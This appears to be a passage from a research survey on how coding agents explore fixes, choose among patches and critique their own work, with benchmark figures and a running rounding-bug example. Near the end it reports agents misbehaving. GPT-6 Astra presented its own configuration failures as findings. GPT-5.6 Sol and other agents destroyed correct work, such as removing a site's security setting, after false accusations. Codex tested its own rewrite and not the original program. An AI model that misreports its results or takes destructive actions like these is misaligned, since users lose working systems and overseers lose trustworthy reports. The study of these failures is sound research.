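All three fixes treat the bug as a problem with the checkout page, so each would make the page show 71 cents but leave the shared function faulty. The agent could compare their merits at length, noting for instance that the first is the shortest and the third is the easiest to test, but comparing them can't reveal the mistake they share.

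A useful alternative would start from a different diagnosis. For example, the agent might correct the shared function and remove the workaround from the invoice code. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent has explored. A better measure is whether the options locate the fault in different places.

### Coverage and selection

An agent that makes several full attempts can still fail, either because none of its patches is correct or because it submits a wrong patch when it also has a correct one. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. Selection is how often the agent picks a correct patch when one exists. The final success rate is the product of the two.

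If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for Qwen3-Coder, the small open model from the PAUSE experiment. On 270 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model's first attempt succeeded 31.9% of the time. For eight attempts, the formula predicts coverage of 1 − 0.681⁸, or about 95%, but the measured coverage was 46.7%.

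A small part of the gap comes from how the model generated its attempts. It always chose the most likely next token on the first attempt and chose with some randomness on the other seven, which made those seven more varied but less accurate. The success rate averaged 26.0% over all eight attempts, so the seven random ones must have averaged about 25%. With those rates, the formula still gives 91%.

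Most of the gap exists because tasks differ in difficulty. If p_i is the chance of solving task i on one attempt, coverage after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all tasks, which is lower than the formula gives for the average p. For example, an agent that solves 47% of tasks about two-thirds of the time and never solves the rest would score 32% on one attempt and 47% on eight, which almost exactly matches Qwen3-Coder's results.

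A task can have a very low p_i because the model makes the same mistake every time. In eight attempts at each task, Qwen3-Coder wrote 5.77 different patches on average but edited only 1.41 different places. Like the three options for the checkout page, its patches differed mainly in how they changed the same code.

Selection then lost most of the extra coverage. Using the model's own tests to choose among its eight patches gave a correct patch on 33.5% of tasks, or 72% of those where a correct patch existed. The first attempt alone was correct on 31.9%, so seven more attempts raised coverage by nearly 15 points but the final score by only 1.6, or about four tasks out of 270. A random pick got 26.0%. A majority vote got 30.0%, which is worse than the first attempt alone, perhaps because a mistake that most attempts share will win the vote.

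### PlanSearch and SWE-Search

In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) argued that repeated attempts gain little because models keep writing very similar wrong programs. They proposed varying the idea behind the program instead of the code, and supported this with two experiments on programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model describe correct programs in ordinary language, then gave the descriptions to GPT-4o-mini. Even a description of ten tokens, which is less than a sentence, significantly raised its success rate. In the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 puzzles, then 25 programs from each sketch. The puzzles excluded any that the model always or never solved. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%, so rewriting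 the code from a bad sketch mostly didn't help. In the rounding example, an agent could implement "patch the checkout page" 25 times without ever fixing the shared function.

Their method, PlanSearch, works as follows:

1. The model lists observations about the puzzle, typically three to six.
2. The software forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. With n observations this gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 combinations, so four observations give 11.
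3. For each combination, the model makes further observations that build on it.
4. The model turns combinations of these observations into strategies written in prose. For more variety, it also writes a second version of each strategy.
5. The model writes a program from each strategy.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch reached 77.0% coverage on LiveCodeBench over 200 attempts, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling. The best score for a single attempt was 41.4%. After only four attempts, GPT-4o-mini with PlanSearch outperformed larger models working without search. Across the models and methods tested, the variety of ideas among the attempts accurately predicted how much results would improve with more attempts.

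Wang and colleagues also found that training can reduce the variety of a model's solutions. The version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite trained to follow instructions did much better than the version without that training when given one attempt, but worse when given many.

The 77.0% figure is based on the assumption of perfect selection. Wang and colleagues considered that assumption reasonable for code because a program can be run against the test cases that come with a puzzle. Bug reports usually come without such tests, so an agent fixing bugs needs another way to choose a solution.

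*SWE-Search* (2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to software agents. This technique builds a tree of possible moves, estimates how promising each branch is and explores the most promising ones further. In one of the system's prompts, a model judges whether a search of the codebase was well focused, whether the files it returned are useful and, most importantly, whether the code it found relates directly to the problem. An evaluation like this can redirect an agent before it writes a patch, but the model may misunderstand the bug in the same way the agent does.

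More recent systems do more to check patches. Mohsin and colleagues cite CoHarden, a 2026 system that writes a test to reproduce the bug before editing, then improves both the test and the fix using deliberately broken versions of the fix. They also list a 2026 result for Agentic Rubrics, which reached 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder by choosing among 16 attempts.

### Nine ways to use extra attempts

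Mohsin and colleagues compared nine procedures on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder and the same harness for each. In the table, an agent step is one interaction between the model and its environment.

| Procedure | Tasks solved | Attempts per task | Places edited per task | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then self-audits | 184 (36.8%) | 4.0 | 1.1 | 189,000 |
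| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 1.0 | – | 41,000 |
| Attempts assigned to places in advance | 210 (42.0%) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 138,000 |
| Blind retry | 213 (42.6%) | – | – | 140,000 |
| Failed edits ruled out | 217 (43.4%) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 131,000 |
| Independent retry | 221 (44.2%) | – | – | 131,000 |
| Failed locations ruled out | 225 (45.0%) | 3.7 | 1.9 | 132,000 |
| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 8.0 | about 2.0 | 276,000 |
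| Search guided by execution | 264 (52.8%) | 3.1 | 1.8 | 133,000 |

Eight samples used nearly seven times as many steps as one attempt, and guided search used about three times as many. The fairest comparison is between guided search and the two kinds of plain retry, because they used about the same number of steps. The retries solved 43 to 51 fewer tasks than guided search. But step counts don't measure the length of the model's output or the time spent running tests, and guided search runs extra tests.

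Small differences in this table, such as the eight-task gap between the two kinds of plain retry, mean little. On its first attempt, the same model solved 37.8% of the 500 tasks here but about 33% in a separate evaluation. Mohsin and colleagues do not explain this difference of about 25 tasks, which is as large as many of the gaps in the table.

In the self-audit procedure, the agent submitted a patch and then reviewed it up to three times. Each review used a forceful prompt to act as a hostile reviewer, assume the patch was wrong, work out the correct result from the bug report alone, and try a long list of edge cases. The agent could run tests and revise its patch, but 78% to 85% of the reviews changed no code. The procedure used more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer tasks. The agent usually stayed with its first guess about where the bug was, and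 self-critique is also limited when it brings in no new evidence.

The prompt tells the agent to run the bug's "FAIL_TO_PASS" tests, SWE-bench's name for the hidden tests that a correct patch must pass. But Mohsin and colleagues state that the agent received no feedback from the grader, so it presumably could not run them.

### Variety of location

If an agent's attempts keep returning to the same location, a developer might tell it to try different ones. Mohsin and colleagues tested this by having the agent rank likely locations before it started, then assigning one attempt to each. The agent edited more locations than under any other procedure but solved 210 tasks, compared with 213 for blind retry. The difference is too small to show that the assignments did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

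One likely reason is that the first guess about location is often right. An attempt at the second or third place on the list is then unlikely to succeed, while another attempt at the first might produce a better edit. In the rounding example, an agent could rank the shared function first, the checkout page second and the invoice module third. One attempt at each would produce one promising patch and two poor ones.

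Two other procedures waited for evidence before moving on. They followed these rules:

- If a test indicates that a location is wrong, skip it in later attempts.
- If the location seems right but the patch is weak, stay there and try a different edit.
- If a patch passes a strong check, stop.

Ruling out the whole location solved 225 tasks, compared with 217 for ruling out only the failed edit, 221 for independent retry and 213 for blind retry. Mohsin and colleagues conclude from the gain over blind retry that varying the location helps when it is done in response to feedback. But a gain of four tasks over independent retry is not convincing evidence.

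The evidence for ruling out a location was also weaker than the prompt implied. The prompt described the listed locations as "ruled out, not merely unpromising", but a location was listed because the agent's test had passed both with and without its patch. That result can mean that the patch was in the wrong place or, as the researchers note in a code comment, that the test never reproduced the bug. The prompt did let the agent return to a listed location if it could explain why the earlier attempt had failed.

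### How the guided search works

The best procedure, which Mohsin and colleagues call differential verification, checks each patch by running the same test twice:

1. The search prepares up to eight candidates, each pairing a location with a way of repairing it.
2. The agent writes a patch for one candidate and a script that should reproduce the bug.
3. The harness runs the script on the patched code, then undoes the patch and runs the script again.
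4. The harness scores the patch, using the rules in the table below.
5. A score of 1.0 or more stops the search. If the script passes both times, the search drops that location.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The script fails without the patch and passes with it, the project's existing tests pass, and the script runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
| The script fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of the other two checks is missing | 1.0 |
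| The script passes with the patch, but the run without it gives no verdict | 0.3 |
| The script passes both times, or gives no usable result | 0 |

The run without the patch catches tests that cannot fail, like some of those in PMCoder's early runs. This run accounts for almost all of the procedure's advantage. When Mohsin and colleagues removed it and tested only the patched code, the search solved 237 tasks instead of 264, about the same as eight samples. It also accepted a patch and stopped early on 118 tasks instead of 102.

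Other parts mattered less. The search solved 261 tasks without the checks on existing tests and changed lines, 256 without the rule for dropping locations, and 246 when it prepared four candidates instead of eight. Removing early stopping did not change the number of tasks solved, but it raised the number of steps per solved task from 503 to 728.

A patch can pass this check and still be wrong. In the rounding example, a script that checks for 71 cents on the checkout page fails on the old code. With the symptom-only patch, the script passes and runs the changed lines. If the existing tests also pass, the patch scores 1.2 and the search stops without examining the shared function.

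The search could also accept the careless change to the shared function, which fixes the checkout page but breaks an invoice test with a tax line of 70.1 cents. The harness's scoring rules treat the invoice test as if it was failing before the patch, so the score drops only to 1.0, which is still enough to stop the search. Running the existing tests on the original code as well would show that the patch had broken one.

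Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that a patch changed the behaviour the script measures. They designed the procedure after studying the model's failures on the same 500 tasks, so it may perform worse on new ones.

It is also unclear how the eight-sample procedure chose its patch. Its score of 46.8% is close to the model's coverage over eight attempts on the same tasks, which works out at about 47.8%, and far above the 33.5% the model scored on 270 of those tasks when it used its own tests to choose. If 46.8% is coverage, guided search beat a baseline that had perfect selection.

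### Eight ways of telling the agent to work

Mohsin and colleagues also ran each task under eight different preambles, which are instructions added to the start of the prompt. Each describes a way of working:

1. Pragmatic: use ordinary engineering judgement and no special method.
2. Test-driven: write a failing test before each piece of code.
3. Behaviour-driven: describe what a user should observe as scenarios, then make each scenario work.
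4. Agile: make the fix in small steps and check each one.
5. Test-driven and agile combined.
6. Root cause: change nothing until you can name the exact cause and use it to predict which inputs will fail.
7. Defensive: fix the reported case, then test unusual inputs.
8. Exploratory: survey the code, then rank two or three plausible locations before choosing one.

At least one of the eight runs fixed the bug in 305 tasks (61.0%). This is a ceiling, because reaching it would require always picking the right patch. It is still well above the coverage of eight attempts with the same prompt, so changing the instructions may produce more useful variety than changing the random choices.

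The experiment can't confirm that the gain comes from variety, though. Mohsin and colleagues report that the combined result beats every single preamble, but they don't give the individual scores. The preambles are long and full of sensible advice, such as reproducing the bug first, so one or two of them may be much better than the plain prompt. Running the best preamble eight times would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

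They conclude that choosing among fixes limits the agent more than producing them does. This seems right for plain repeated attempts, where the model's own tests added so little. But none of the eight runs solved the other 195 tasks, so even a perfect selector would leave 39% of the bugs unfixed. Guided search came within 41 tasks of that ceiling.

Of these, the exploratory preamble comes closest to comparing options in prose, because it makes the agent write down competing locations and its reasons for each. The experiment can't show whether the comparison helped without a score for that preamble.

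### Training the model to explore and test

Prompts and harness rules have to steer the model on every task. Mohsin and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into the model, using 230 of the 500 tasks for training and the other 270 for evaluation.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 5,061 recorded examples from the earlier experiments. Examples counted for more if the patch was correct, if the run explored something new, and if it took fewer steps.

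The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. For each task, the model wrote a patch and a test. The harness then created wrong versions of the patch and checked whether the test rejected them. In the rounding example, a wrong version might round every fraction of a cent up. A test that checks only that 70.5 becomes 71 would accept this version, but adding a check that 70.1 becomes 70 would catch the error.

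The reward for an attempt was:

R = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

Here "correct" is 1 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. "Verification" is mainly the share of wrong patches that the model's test rejects, with a bonus of 0.5 if it rejects all of them and a penalty if it gives the wrong result for the model's own patch. "Edit" and "process" are smaller rewards for choosing a good location and for reproducing the bug first. The weights ensure that a correct patch always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, no matter how good the wrong patch's accompanying test is.

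On the 270 evaluation tasks, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt correct | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Coverage over eight attempts | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| Correct when the model's tests choose | 33.5% | 38.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct when picking at random | 26.0% | 30.2% | 36.0% |
| Selection | 72% | 75% | 83% |

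After training, the model scored higher with one attempt than the original model did when it chose from eight. Choosing from eight attempts also helped more, adding 7.5 points to the first attempt's score, compared with 1.6 before training.

The change in the tests explains why selection improved. Before training, the typical test contained no assertions, the lines that compare a result with the expected value. A test without them can fail if the program crashes, but it can't detect a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, the typical test contained 11 assertions.

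Better patches and better tests both contributed to the improvement. The original model scored 31.9% with its own patches and tests. Replacing only its tests with the trained model's raised the score to 36.5%, replacing only its patches raised it to 38.5%, and replacing both raised it to 43.0%.

Rewarding exploration had a smaller effect. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the extra weight for exploration from the imitation stage, the average number of places edited over eight attempts fell from 1.98 to 1.74. The first-attempt score fell by only 0.4 points (about one task), and coverage fell by 0.7 points. Removing the exploration terms from the reinforcement stage lowered the score by 1.5 points.

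Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches reached 39.6%, achieving just over half of the full method's gain over the imitation stage. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from learning which patches and tests work, not from visiting more places.

Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the agent, helped produce the wrong patches for training. Its strength wasn't essential, since the first-attempt score fell from 43.0% to 41.1% when the wrong patches came from a model about the same size as the agent.

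The gains partly carried over to other benchmarks. First-attempt scores rose from 20.4% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench and from 2.3% to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 harder tasks, the model solved none before or after training. Smaller models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also improved.

The trained model's tests still misjudge many patches. They rejected 74% of wrong patches written by other systems and accepted 78% of correct ones. An agent using these tests to choose a patch would sometimes discard a good fix and submit a bad one. The researchers had also used the 270 tasks earlier, when designing the method.

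### Do stronger models explore more?

Qwen3-Coder is a small open model. Leading models solve many more tasks on the first attempt, so extra attempts have less room to help them on easy bugs, but they may also produce more varied ideas.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without built-in reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. The PlanSearch results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini also came from models without built-in reasoning, so they may overstate the problem for current models. However, none of the models in Evans's study, even the reasoning models, proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist.

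Recent tests by Epoch AI suggest that leading models still don't explore enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

One example comes from an earlier round in October, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as 11 realistic tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second run with a larger token limit would have exposed the mistake.

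These tasks are more open-ended than fixing a bug, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In the November test, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If coding agents have the same preference, they may choose their own patch over a better one from someone else.

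## Self-critique without new evidence

In the strictest form of self-critique, called intrinsic self-correction, a model rereads its own plan or patch, looks for faults and revises it without test results, tool output or outside opinions. Much of what developers call self-review is not intrinsic self-correction, because the agent also runs tests or opens new files. Most of the experiments below use short programs or questions with known answers, and few concern plans.

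### The case for and against

The main argument for self-critique is that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding one, because a reviewer needs only one input that goes wrong, while an author has to get every part of the program right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes Claude Haiku reviewing a faulty greatest common divisor function. Without running the code, Haiku traced the call for 35 and 21, found that the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments, and moved one term to fix it.

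The argument against self-critique without new evidence is that a model that misunderstood the request while writing code may well misunderstand it again while reviewing, and the code will look right. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernized old code and then judged whether their versions still behaved the same way. In 262 cases the behaviour had changed, and the models approved 83 of them (31.7%). They did a little worse when the change affected how the code handles numbers, approving 75 of 207 (36.2%). Five models caught essentially all of their own behaviour changes, while five others missed between 20% and 100% of theirs.

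Some of those changes may have been hard for any reviewer to notice. Tsui (2026), whose results *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes, isolated the effect of authorship by showing models identical errors as either their own output or someone else's. Models often corrected an error in the outside text but not in their own, with an average blind-spot rate of 64.5%. The 14 models had no built-in reasoning, so the figure may be too high for current coding agents.

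Either argument can hold in the rounding example, depending on what the agent has already read. Suppose it has corrected the shared function and has the invoice module in its context window. A second look could catch the problem, because the agent needs only arithmetic to see that the old workaround now makes some invoices too high. But if it never opened the invoice module, rereading won't reveal the workaround.

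Self-critique can also spoil a good patch. Suppose the agent has correctly fixed the function and removed the workaround. The workaround used to stop invoices from coming out low, so a critic reading the change might report its deletion as a fault and put it back, which would break the invoices.

### When a critic helps and when it does harm

Whether self-critique pays off depends on how often it repairs faulty work and how often it breaks correct work. Let:

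- a be the share of work that is already correct
- d be the share of faulty work in which the critic detects the fault
- r be the share of detected faults that the model then repairs
- f be the share of correct work in which the critic reports a fault that isn't there
- h be the chance that such a false alarm leads to an edit that breaks the work

Faulty work makes up 1 − a of the total, and a share dr of it becomes correct. Correct work makes up a, and a share fh of it becomes faulty. The change in the success rate is therefore:

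(1 − a)dr − afh

Suppose d = 0.5, r = 0.3, f = 0.2 and h = 0.5. An agent that is right 30% of the time gains 10.5 points from repairs and loses 3 to damage, for a net gain of 7.5 points. An agent that is right 70% of the time gains 4.5 points and loses 7, for a net loss of 2.5. The critic is equally good in both cases, but the stronger agent's work has fewer faults to repair and more correct work to damage. With these values, the net change is zero when the agent is right a = dr / (dr + fh) = 60% of the time.

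*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula with two measured rates: the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs (dr) and the share of right answers that it breaks (fh). Zhang had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers without new information. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 recent LiveCodeBench puzzles, then reviewed them without running any code. The table shows two results from each study.

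| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, programming puzzles | 71.6% | 63.6% | 7.2% | +12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, programming puzzles | 91.4% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 0.0 |

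The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but its accuracy fell because it started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. The models were tested on different tasks, so this illustrates the formula but isn't a fair comparison of them.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 of the 33 that had failed and broke 6 of the 83 that had worked. One fix restored values that the draft had wrongly deleted from a data structure, while one of the working programs broke because the review removed a check that protected an edge case. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a 91.4% pass rate before review, fixed three programs and broke three. If GPT-5.5 had started from that pass rate and had fixed and broken programs at the same rates as before, its review would have lowered the pass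 rate by about one percentage point.

GPT-5.5's result is the best evidence here that self-critique can help a capable model with code, but there are reasons for caution. The prompt called the draft a "submitted solution" without saying who wrote it, which may have avoided the blind spot Tsui found. At least one of the GPT-5.5 drafts failed only because formatting marks around the program stopped the grader from reading it, so some of the fixes may not have involved logic. GPT-5.5 also spent less than half as long as Opus on its first drafts. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already done most of the checking a reviewer could do, in which case GPT-5.5's second pass partly made up for a hasty first one.

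In practice, the rates change with the agent. A strong agent's remaining faults tend to be subtle, which lowers d, but a stronger critic can also raise fewer false alarms. When Farrag asked models to review correct programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

A net change of zero can mean that a model made as many repairs as mistakes, as Opus 4.7 did, or that it changed nothing. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change each of its answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems. It never changed an answer, although only 533 were right. It chose to keep 869, and the software kept nearly all of the others because the model gave no clear decision. Most of the self-audits that Mohsin and colleagues ran also changed no code.

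If revising good answers causes the damage, a developer might revise only the doubtful ones. Zhang trained a small classifier to select which answers to revise, based on the model's confidence and the format of its first answer. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier selected. On a causal reasoning test, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on data it hadn't been trained on.

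### The debate since 2023

Three papers from 2023 started the argument, and they disagree less than their titles suggest because they tested different things.

*Self-Refine*, in which one model drafts, criticizes and revises, showed that a model could improve its output using its own feedback. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a later study of the method, describes it as effective for stylistic tasks such as making code more readable. For these tasks, h is close to zero because a needless change to a variable name rarely breaks anything.

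*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied problems with right and wrong answers. As summarized in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), it found that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without an external signal. It also found that self-correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own programs. According to Xiang and colleagues, the gains were modest because the models were poor at explaining what was wrong with their own code. Gains were larger when a stronger model did the repairs, and human debugging worked much better than the models' own feedback. The models also had execution feedback, so the result suggests that diagnosis can be the bottleneck even when a program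 is known to fail.

Recent tests on code mostly support the sceptics. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) gave seven models one round of Self-Refine on three Python benchmarks, always starting from the same draft. Correctness fell in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and rose in four. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, critic models reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the author model introduced bugs while trying to fix them. This happened even when the same model filled both roles, and it was worse with smaller critics.

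Simulating a run of the code doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), two open models had to predict their programs' output and use the predictions to revise the programs. Without special training for this, they did slightly worse than when they answered once. They often predicted the output incorrectly, and they ignored the feedback from the simulated run.

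Some evidence, mostly from outside programming, favors self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that it raised the pooled score on every benchmark tested. On SAT questions, at most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong. On two harder sets, the figure reached 13.25% for some models, but the average score still rose. Gemini Pro, one of the stronger models, gained less than weaker ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames. Zhang's results were more evenly mixed, with revision lowering accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 with yes/no reading questions.

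Self-refinement should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving code, including self-refinement, with a simple alternative that generates several programs and ranks them with the help of a code analyser, using the same number of model calls. The alternative matched or beat self-refinement in nearly every comparison on measures of complexity, security and judged quality that the ranking did not directly optimize. On HumanEval+, a set of short and probably contaminated tasks, almost every technique also lowered the test scores of the two models that had started highest, as the formula would predict near the top of a benchmark. But on contest problems published after the models' training, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

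### Finding faults in correct code

The false-alarm rate f is the hardest of the five quantities to notice in ordinary use, because a developer who sees a plausible criticism doesn't usually know that the code was right. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured it by giving five models short programs along with the written requirements. Every task came in a correct and a buggy version. The models could not run anything, and each saw three prompts:

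1. Say whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no.
2. Say yes or no, and explain why.
3. Say yes or no; if no, explain why and fix the code.

Jin and Chen found that the longer prompts made most models reject more correct programs, which they call overcorrection. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it had to explain and propose a fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted also fell, from 2.4% to zero, so it had become stricter overall.

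When the models rejected correct code, they most often claimed that the logic was wrong (48.2% of cases), frequently without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement. In a small share, they raised concerns about numerical precision or rounding that the task never mentioned. In the rounding example, a critic might object that accountants sometimes round half a cent to the nearest even number, and change a correct function to do so. That would bring back the original bug, where 70.5 cents becomes 70.

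Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models from six vendors, using the same programs and prompts and adding Java versions of some tasks. The models reviewed programs they hadn't written, so the experiment measures review without new evidence but not how a review is affected when the reviewer shares the author's misreading.

Farrag also audited the benchmarks and found serious errors. In one benchmark, the released code defined its tests but never called them, so 252 buggy programs were counted as passing. That benchmark's 533 pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so a single mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times. The table shows how often reviewers rejected programs labelled correct.

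| Study and labels | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels and scoring | 14.9% | – | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after the audit | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after checking disputed programs by hand and by counterexample | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |

On the audited programs, asking models for an explanation and a fix raised false rejection by 5.4 points (uncertainty range 4.0 to 6.7). It rose in all six models. So the effect Jin and Chen reported is real, but much smaller in current models.

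The last row accounts for defects that the audit missed. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the "correct" programs that reviewers had rejected, and eventually confirmed real defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Many were obscure, such as those involving numbers too large for Java to store. In one batch of 39 newly confirmed defects, a reviewer had already named the fault in 29. Some of what looked like overcorrection was therefore good reviewing that the benchmark had marked as wrong. The final rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mostly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

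The longer prompt hardly changed how many bugs the reviewers caught. They accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. The longer prompt caused more false alarms, but it also gave developers something to inspect. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted bug.

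Seeing the results of the examples in the requirement lowered false rejection by only 1.5 points on the audited labels, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero on the corrected ones. In a separate trial, Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra had permission to run the programs it reviewed. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In nearly every session where it ran anything, it first replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that, so the run couldn't show whether the original had a fault.

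### What happens to correct programs

A false alarm costs a developer some time. It costs more if an agent acts on it, which is what h measures.

When Farrag's reviewers rejected a program labelled correct and offered a fix, Farrag ran the fix against the task's tests. Of 406 such edits, 335 passed, 50 failed and 21 would not run, mostly because the edit had changed the function's name or return type. This means 17.5% of the edits did damage. Excluding programs that had real defects, 35 of 121 edits did damage, or 28.9%, with a wide uncertainty range of 14.1% to 43.7%. Farrag also cites Kim (2026), who found that self-refinement without execution feedback can break code that already passes its tests.

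The edits to buggy programs did much better. Of the 3,643 edits, 93.1% passed the tests, though the pass rate fell to 85.1% on the two strictest test sets.

These figures put d at about 0.99, r at 0.93, f at 0.059 and h at 0.289 in the formula, so applying every suggested edit would raise the success rate if fewer than about 98% of the programs were already correct. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 90% for GPT-5.5's reviews of its own puzzle solutions. The self-audits that Mohsin and colleagues tested gave no gain even to an agent that failed most of its tasks.

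The difference probably comes from the kinds of faults involved. Most of the bugs Farrag's reviewers saw had been planted in short, correct functions, and the reviewers were shown the requirement. The faults in an agent's own code remain after it has already tried once to get the code right. In a real project they may also depend on files the agent never read, as the workaround does. So although Farrag's numbers are good evidence that models can spot a local slip by reading, they give little support to the idea that an agent can find its own wrong diagnosis.

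### Finding a fault, hearing of one, and agreeing with the user

Developers often ask for self-critique with a question such as "What's wrong with this patch?" That question does not distinguish between three situations that affect a model very differently.

Sometimes the model must judge for itself whether the work has a fault, and where. This seems to be the hard part. *Looping Is Not Reliability* cites work by Tyen and colleagues showing that models often fail to locate errors that they can correct once they know the location.

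When a user describes a real fault, the model gets outside evidence. Lee, Kim and Lee measured the difference this makes using RefineBench, a test of how well models refine their answers. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3%, gaining only 1.8 points over repeated rounds, and GPT-5 reached 29.1%. With specific feedback on what to fix, commercial models and large open models got close to a perfect score within five turns. In the formula, r was high and d was low.

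Sometimes the user only suspects a fault, or asks the question about every patch out of habit. The question may be worded just as it would be if the user had found a fault, but it contains no information about the code. A model that treats it as a report of a real fault will look for something to change.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to false accusations. In each of 365 tasks, an agent has correct, finished work and records that support it, but a message, file or other part of the workspace blames that work for a later problem. The facts that would disprove the accusation are in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

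In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error and asks the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections. It removed the setting anyway, and the site lost its secure connections.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, false accusations led the agent to damage the work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate and MiniMax-M2.7 the highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 48.2%. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and acted on it. Several stronger models more often cited the evidence in favour of the work but damaged it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did in 11.5% of runs. Accusations in the project's standing files were especially effective, with the agent accepting the claim and making the destructive change in 39.7% of those runs.

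Checking the work earlier in the same session did little to protect it. When agents had completed and verified the work in that session, they relied on the evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often than when they had inherited the work. The average damage was about the same.

The tasks cover six domains, so these rates aren't specific to code. Because every accusation is false, an agent that refused all criticism would get a perfect score. A useful agent has to fix real faults when a user reports them, but Mao and colleagues leave tests of true accusations to future work.

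### How to word a critique

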